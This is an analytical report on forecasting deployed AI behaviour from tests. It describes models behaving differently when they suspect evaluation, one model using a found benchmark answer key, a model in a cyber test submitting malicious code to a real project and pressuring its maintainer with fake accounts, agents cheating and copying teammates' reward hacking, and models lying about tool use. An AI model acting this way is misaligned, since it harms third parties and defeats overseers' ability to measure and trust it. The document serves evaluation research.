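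If a model carries out an attack in a test, it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test. Test results are weaker evidence of how often it would attack in use. They are weakest as evidence that a bad behaviour stays below some limit, because a model could suppress that behaviour whenever it detects a test.

Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, show that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Training against covert behaviour also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising tests better.

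Awareness of being tested can also raise a capability score. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of some questions that they belonged to a web-research benchmark, then found the answer key and used it.

### A replay of an attack on a real person

In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute uses these conditions to learn what models can do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.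 AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", so it could have attacked because it mistakenly believed they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the situation. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated responses from the internet.

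Mythos 5 attacked in every observed sample, even when given all 16 pieces of added information. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four pieces were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. A questionnaire about harm would therefore have predicted its actions poorly.

An explicit prohibition had more effect. When the summary also told the model not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 31 percent). This is a large reduction, but the rate is still worrying given the direct prohibition.

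These results are evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the target was simulated. They are not conclusive, because the replay was itself a simulation and the model may have doubted the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, in which the wish to complete a task influences the conclusions. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

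The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not go through with an attack:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
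| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 might attack where the obstacles are smaller. The zero for Opus 5.5 is uncertain because Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 percent of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

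The test may instead overstate how readily GPT-6 Astra would attack outside it. The model stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, and a model might attack more readily if it believes nothing is real. But such beliefs can be wrong. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model states that its surroundings are simulated.

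### Ranking models and predicting rates

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results on how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. The company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

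Such a test is better suited to ranking models than to predicting how often they will cheat in use. All the models face the same scenarios, so if these are twice as tempting as real work for every model, the order stays the same. This is the argument that radiation researchers use when they compare ions with gamma rays in the same mice. It fails if different models cheat on different kinds of task, as in this invented example:

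| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tasks | 2% | 10% |
| Cheating on file clean-up | 30% | 10% |
| Average in a test with half of each | 16% | 10% |
| Average in use, with 90 percent coding | 4.8% | 10% |

Model A looks worse in the test but cheats less in use. The models at the two ends of Gray Swan's ranking probably differ too much for such a reversal. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. An error by a factor of four, as in the earlier illustration of variation between species, would still leave a ratio of about 20. The order of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol is much less certain.

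The rates depend on the choice of scenarios. Gray Swan reports an average over all 25, so a model would score 0.8 percent if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. Its rate in use would be 0.2 percent if tasks like that one made up 1 percent of its real work, and 10 percent if they made up half. Repeating the 25 scenarios would not show which figure is closer to the actual rate, because that depends on what customers ask the model to do.

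How often an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A company that tested agents one at a time and then deployed them in teams could underestimate cheating by a large factor.

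Cheating on minor tasks may also predict more serious harm, a view quoted in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). An Anthropic study from August 2026, mentioned in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives this view some support. It found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But that result concerns the effects of training and does not establish that a model with twice the cheating rate is twice as likely to cause serious harm. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs but never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 100 scenarios. Evaluators would need results from many models on both kinds of test to find out how closely the two rates are related.

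## Comparing test results with the behaviour of deployed AI systems

To calculate a transfer factor, evaluators need measurements of the same behaviour before and after a model's release. OpenAI has made these measurements for its chat models with deployment simulation, the replay method mentioned in the first section. Most of the failures counted are minor, but the results give measured values for a ratio that has so far been hypothetical.

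### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues take users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, then checks each response for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output.

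The forecast is the share of responses that the grader flags. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model. Some grading errors therefore cancel out of the transfer factor, just as a species' general sensitivity to radiation cancels out of a ratio between the effects of two kinds of radiation. If the grader misses half of all cases both times, the true rates are twice the reported ones, but the transfer factor is still correct.

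The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results describe ordinary chat.

Replayed conversations look much more like real use than most tests do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test, it classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of replayed conversations and at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from conventional evaluations.

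The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from older data.

### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues, as rates per 100,000 responses. The last column is the transfer factor, the actual rate divided by the forecast.

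| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Transfer factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
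| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The method's best result was for lying about tools, where the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple. Its worst was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

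Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly. The published GPT-5.4 rates allow a comparison with a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Both forecasts have a correlation of about 0.87 with the actual rates and a median error of about 1.5.

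The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this forecast of no change, but overall it did not. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.66), so the result does not show that either forecast is better.

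This way of scoring gives common behaviours more weight. The simulation's 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts worsened its score more than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were nine times as frequent. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have come out ahead. An early version of the analysis listed GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, and this error put the simulation ahead on average, though not significantly.

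The simulation did better where behaviour changed. It had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The categories that changed this much matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before release which they will be. Selecting them also favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each.

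### Scaling up scores on difficult prompts

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a method based on conventional tests. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in normal use. On the prompts about hate, GPT-5.4 failed at a rate of 5,700 per 100,000, compared with 39 per 100,000 in normal use. The ratio of the second rate to the first, the transfer factor, is about 0.007, so the raw test score is useless as a forecast of the failure rate in normal use.

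To turn the scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

If α is 1, this becomes

new model's rate in use = old model's rate in use × (new model's test score ÷ old model's test score)

which is the relative-potency argument. The fitted version is more flexible, because α can allow for tests that exaggerate or understate the differences between models. However, it estimates two parameters from only three models.

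The simulation beat this method in six of the nine categories that had difficult prompts. The p-value was 0.047, but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in that method after seeing the outcomes. The difference was clearer in predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in these categories over three releases, the simulation got the direction right for 12 and the difficult prompts for seven. Three of the prompts' six failures were for extremism, where every model had a perfect test score, so the method could not predict any change.

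Perfect scores also caused the method's two largest errors. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. For extremism, the line predicted 0.1 and the actual rate was 4.6. A model that passes every difficult prompt can still fail regularly across many ordinary conversations.

The same data can be used to check the relative-potency argument, which works only if the relation between test and use is the same for every model. The next table shows each model's rate in use, per 100,000 responses, divided by its percentage of failures on the difficult prompts. The values within each row would be equal if the argument held exactly.

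| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Harassment | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Sexual content | 13 | 8 | 23 | 16 |
| Hate | 1.0 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

The relation is fairly stable for violence but varies almost ninefold for hate. Sampling error probably explains part of this variation, since a failure rate of 2 percent may represent only a few prompts. Another likely reason is that the prompts come from older models' failures, and developers who fix those failures improve the test score more than they improve behaviour in general.

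Using the plain ratio to forecast from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 would have worked poorly. It can be calculated for seven categories, and in all but hate and harassment it comes no closer than assuming no change. The gamma rays and ions compared in mouse experiments stay the same from year to year, whereas AI developers change their models partly in response to the tests.

### Unrealistic simulation and changing users

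A replay forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with a third measurement. After GPT-5.4's release, they replayed its own users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The transfer factor then splits exactly into two parts:

actual rate ÷ forecast = (actual rate ÷ rate in own-user replay) × (rate in own-user replay ÷ forecast)

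In the first part, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference not due to chance comes from the simulated environment. In the second, the model and the environment are the same, but one set of conversations comes from GPT-5.4's users and the other from GPT-5.2's users. The two errors can partly cancel if they have opposite signs.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software running the model differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since replaced it.

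The change of users is the closest equivalent to the population correction in radiation risk estimates. Replay measures its effect more cleanly than studies of nuclear workers measure the effect of a change in population, because OpenAI can run the same model on both sets of conversations and compare the results.

However, 2.5 is the largest shift between two similar models released about three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts would remain accurate after a large change in what a model can do. For example, if a new model can manage someone's bank account, conversations with older models will contain hardly any such requests. Even for a single model, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than they changed at the next release, although OpenAI's adjustments to its products may partly explain this. The researchers think that using only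 the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts than using conversations from longer periods, as they did.

Later results suggest that the environment has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares replays of GPT-5.5 with real GPT-5.5 conversations and reports a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures cover only the first part of the transfer factor, so they are not comparable with the full forecast error of 1.5. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. The new forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but an earlier version of the simulation had missed most cases of this behaviour, so the forecast needs checking against real use.

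Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat. An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model generate the tools' responses. To measure realism, a judge compares a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and picks the one that looks real. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time at first. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the simulator had a copy of the code, records of earlier tool use, the original session and read-only access to other services.

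### Replaying public conversations

WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Researchers outside OpenAI can replay these conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of them with five OpenAI models and compared the results with real use in 19 categories.

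Williams and colleagues found that 95 percent of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the actual rate, a factor of about 11. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65. WildChat was also moderately good at showing which models were most prone to a given failure, and it reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in actual use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent conversations.

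The forecasts were surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two to three years old, about two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. They were also not much worse when Sheahan and Carroll hid the model's private reasoning from the grader, as outside researchers would have to. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

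The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times those in the other categories. This figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour as a whole, since the six categories make up most of that group. A few extreme errors may dominate the calculation. The forecasts were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for sampling error, so the weakness is real even if its size is unclear. It probably arises because WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools or works through a long task.

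### A worked transfer factor

The WildChat result is enough for a calculation like those in radiation protection. Suppose an outside evaluator replays 100,000 conversations with a new model and finds a certain failure 10 times. Assume that the transfer factor is lognormal with a median of 1, and that 95 percent of its values lie within a factor of 11. On the natural-log scale, its standard deviation is then

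ln 11 ÷ 1.96 = 1.22

and the geometric standard deviation (GSD) is e^1.22, or about 3.4. The 95 percent range for the rate in use is 10 divided by 11 to 10 multiplied by 11, or roughly 1 to 110 per 100,000. The mean is about 21, twice the median.

Even an unlimited number of WildChat conversations would remove only about 7 percent of the total variance. With 10 observed cases, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the log scale, so it contributes 0.10 of the total variance of 1.50. The rest comes from differences between WildChat and current use, and from faults in the simulation.

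The assumption of a median of 1 may be too favourable. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in 12 categories, too high in seven and exact in one. The transfer factors have a geometric mean of about 1.5, or 1.3 excluding calculator hacking. All five errors of more than twofold were underestimates. Of the 27 forecasts of disallowed content over three releases, 18 were too low and eight too high. An evaluator could correct for this by multiplying each forecast by about 1.3, but OpenAI has since changed its simulation, so the bias may have changed too.

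The lognormal shape is a bigger problem. For OpenAI's own conversations, the median error of 1.5 can be used to set the spread. Half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation on the log scale is

ln 1.5 ÷ 0.674 = 0.60

This corresponds to a geometric standard deviation of 1.8 and puts 95 percent of errors within a factor of 3.2. A 21-fold error is about five standard deviations from the centre (ln 21 ÷ 0.60). A lognormal distribution would produce an error that large, in either direction, about once in 2.5 million forecasts, whereas OpenAI had at least one in 60 forecasts.

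The error at the 95 percent point also suggests a thicker tail. Sheahan and Carroll describe the WildChat errors as 1.86 times as large as those from OpenAI's own data. If that comparison refers to the 95 percent limit, the limit for OpenAI's data is a factor of about 6 instead of 3.2. The following table compares three distributions:

| Distribution of the log error | 95 percent of errors within | Chance of an error of 21-fold or more |
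|---|---|---|
| Normal, set by the median error of 1.5 | 3.2-fold | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Normal, set by the 95 percent limit of about 6 | 6-fold | 1 in 1,300 |
| Student's t with three degrees of freedom, set by the median error of 1.5 | 5.4-fold | 1 in 100 |

Student's t-distribution has thicker tails than the normal distribution. In this example it roughly matches the median, the 95 percent limit and the one very large error. Three degrees of freedom is only an illustration, since a single extreme value cannot determine the shape of a tail. The 60 forecasts are also not independent, because they come from the same categories and share much of the same software.

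Thick tails make the average hard to calculate. If the log of the transfer factor follows a t-distribution, the factor's mean is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum, as NASA does for its dose-rate correction. The mean then depends on the maximum chosen. A rate of misbehaviour cannot exceed 100 percent, but for a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000, that limit still allows a transfer factor of almost 60,000.

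Forecasts may be better divided into two kinds. In most cases the simulation includes whatever triggers the behaviour and the errors are small, but occasionally it leaves the trigger out and the forecast can be wrong by almost any amount. Calculator hacking seems to belong to the second kind, since most of the error came from the environment. An evaluator who can identify such behaviours in advance, for example because they depend on a tool that the simulation reproduces badly, should forecast a much wider range for them than for other behaviours.

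### Rare and severe failures

The failures in these studies are common enough to count and usually mild enough for a company to observe after release without much harm. The outcomes that worry governments most are too rare and too harmful to study this way. OpenAI states that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including it, but a billion conversations would include about 100 cases.

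New kinds of failure are harder to find than known ones, because no one has written a grader for them. OpenAI used an automated audit to search the conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour. It found calculator hacking in a reconstruction of GPT-5.1's release, and nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The GPT-5.4 result rules out only behaviours more frequent than about 1 in 35,000 responses, a rate that would produce almost 29,000 cases in a billion responses. It also assumes that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and one success with a fairly common behaviour is not enough to establish that.

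Evaluators can measure lower failure rates by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations about a dangerous subject, and these conversations make up 0.1 percent of use. The overall rate is then 1 in 10 million. Evaluators who replay 100,000 conversations on that subject can expect about 10 failures, and they can multiply the rate they find by 0.001 to get the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions. Evaluators would need to know which conversations are risky and how common they are, and Williams and colleagues point out that the method fails if a new ability creates risks that old conversations do not elicit.

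Another approach extrapolates from the worst cases in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then uses the pattern among the highest probabilities to predict how risk grows with the number of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the following formula to the chance of meeting at least one very risky query:

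chance of at least one in n queries = 1 − (share of queries that are not very risky)^n

If 1 query in 10,000 is very risky, the chance of at least one such query is about 1 percent in 100 queries and 63 percent in 10,000. The 2026 paper tested forecasts of this kind on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30 percent of the set to predict the rest. The forecasts were reliable, but the two parts of the set were very similar. The 2025 paper covers deployments up to a thousand times as large as the test, but assumes that they receive the same kind of queries. Both papers therefore account for the number of queries but not for the change in users and environment that caused most of the errors in OpenAI's forecasts.

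Evaluators could also use common failures as a guide to severe ones, hoping that the two rise and fall together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides some evidence on whether they do. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitoring program graded any misaligned behaviour from 1 to 4. Level 3 means actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. Level 4 means that the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

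| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | 0.70 |
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) | 0.47 |
| Tasks flagged at level 4 | 0 | 0 | – |

Mild and severe flags both became less common. Because there were so few severe cases, the ratio for severe flags has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.70, so the two kinds may have fallen by about the same proportion. No ratio can be calculated for level 4 because both counts are zero. Zero cases in 54,218 tasks are compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 18,000.

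These replays were also less convincing than those of ordinary chat. The possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. Excluding tasks where a test came up in either model's reasoning made little difference, and Astra still had 57 percent fewer severe flags. This exclusion covers only suspicions that appear in the written reasoning.

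The step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol went differently. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, the forecasts for chat showed about the same amount of disallowed content as before and about 30 percent fewer cases of misrepresenting finished work. But in simulated coding tasks, the new model took level-3 actions more often than the old one, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its employees. This match is good evidence for the coding simulation, but anyone who relied on the common chat failures would have missed an increase in severe ones. OpenAI suspects that the new model's greater persistence partly caused the increase. Persistence does little harm in a short conversation but can do a lot in a long task with access to other people's files.

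Sheahan and Carroll found closer agreement between two very different tests. They ranked models from four companies by how often a grader found any fault in their responses to WildChat conversations, then compared this with rankings from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. For the 11 models in both, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Everyday faults may reflect a general tendency that also leads to serious ones. Less encouragingly, Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may itself largely measure everyday faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. They do not know which explanation is right, and cannot tell from the rankings because neither test was compared with serious misbehaviour in real use.

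Some severe failures also depend on situations that are rare in ordinary use. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute does not know how much the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected these results. The 12 percent attack rate without any mention of internet access is compatible with the absence of level-4 flags in more than 54,000 coding tasks, because those tasks may never have put the model in a similar position. The overall rate in use depends on how often customers create such situations, which neither the attack test nor the replay measures.

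## Expert estimates of harm from AI test scores

Replaying conversations cannot measure crimes that people commit elsewhere with a model's help, and nobody has a reliable count of them. Evaluators who want to know how much harm a test score implies have therefore turned to expert elicitation, in which specialists estimate the missing numbers and state how uncertain they are.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used this method to build nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Each model has the same form:

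expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

AI companies typically set thresholds for what a model can do and add safeguards when a test result crosses one. Murray and colleagues object that this approach doesn't measure the risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. A threshold could instead be a percentage rise in cybercrime, but that requires an estimate of current damage, which *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* aims to provide.

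### From a test score to annual damage

The SaferAI team first chose nine scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from amateurs redirecting invoice payments to state agencies stealing weapons designs. For each one, the team estimated what the inputs would be if attackers gained nothing from AI, using mostly data from before criminals widely adopted AI.

The team then divided the probability of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as entering a network. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. Experts estimate each probability assuming that the previous step has succeeded.

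The calculation represents AI capability using two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An expert looks at one task, imagines an AI system that can solve it and every easier task, and estimates how likely an attacker with that system is to complete a given step. Repeating this estimate for harder tasks links test scores to each input in the calculation.

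Real systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the team needed a conversion rule. The best BountyBench result it knew of came from an OpenAI agent that had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to find only the 14 easiest flaws. An agent that finds a few very hard flaws may help criminals differently from one that reliably finds easy ones, and the rule does not account for that difference.

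The experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each question they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers in a moderated workshop and then answer again separately, without having to agree.

A program fits a distribution to each answer. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses one with the mean

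mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

An estimate with a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 50 has a mean of 15. In each Monte Carlo run, the program picks one expert at random, draws every input from that expert's distributions and multiplies them. The resulting range reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

### Ransomware against small firms

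In one scenario, groups of about ten criminals rent ransomware from a larger gang. They enter a firm's network through an unpatched flaw, copy its data, encrypt its computers and demand payment. The firms have annual revenues of $10 million to $50 million. Murray and colleagues use these inputs for a world without AI:

| Input | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
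| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Entering the network | 60% | 25 to 90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20 to 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25 to 90% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50 to 80% |
| Average ransom, counting firms that pay nothing | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Five further steps have probabilities between 80 and 90 percent, and all nine together give a 6.4 percent chance of success. The damage without AI is then

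10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The number of groups comes from several rough estimates. The team started with about 700 criminal partners of ransomware gangs and assumed that 200 of them were ten-person groups. It then assumed that 40 percent of those groups target firms of this size, that 40 percent of the groups targeting such firms both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of the groups doing both enter through software flaws. Published figures relevant to the share that both steal and encrypt data ranged from 30 to 96 percent, partly because they measure different things.

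The number of attempts is also uncertain because criminals do not report the ones that fail. The team estimated 150 a year based on staff time, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the need for regular income. It chose 200.

If all the ranges are treated as lognormal, the formula for independent factors gives a combined geometric standard deviation of about 4.6. Roughly 54 percent of the uncertainty comes from the number of groups, 25 percent from the probability of success, 14 percent from the number of attempts and 7 percent from the damage per attack. Better data on the number of groups would therefore narrow the estimate of harm without AI more than better data on any other input.

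The team could partly check this estimate against real payments. The estimate's inputs imply about $20 million a year in ransoms for the ten groups. Scaling this up to the roughly 3,000 people in the business gives about $600 million, compared with $813 million in recorded ransom payments worldwide in 2024. This supports the estimate's order of magnitude, although the scaling assumes that every criminal earns about the same.

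No such check exists for the figures with AI:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves the hardest tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million estimate is not comparable with the $102 million estimate without AI, because it is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million is a simple product of most likely values. Their similarity therefore does not show that AI had no effect. Within the table, the most likely damage nearly doubles from the first row to the second. The second row is probably the better guide to late 2026, since GPT-6.2 Astra has succeeded in all 12 attacks on the simulated company network described earlier.

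The figures in this table come from language models used in place of experts. Nine human experts also estimated the effect of AI in this scenario. Their estimates of the increase in total damage were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. A small number of extreme outcomes dominated the mean of their distribution, which was above the 75th percentile of the simulated values.

### Language models in place of experts

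Eliciting estimates from human experts is slow. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and each gave about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team got its estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, which played five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

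In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70 percent lower. Its answers also varied less, perhaps because one model played all five roles with the same knowledge and blind spots. The human experts gave wider ranges for more capable AI, as one would expect for systems that nobody had yet seen, but the language model's ranges showed no clear pattern.

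In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, the best AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The language model predicted that AI tools would cause these attackers some friction, and it often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges. In the earlier example, changing the range from 0–50 to 5–15 lowers the mean from 15 to 10, although the most likely value is still 10. Part of the apparent benefit therefore comes from how the model expressed uncertainty.

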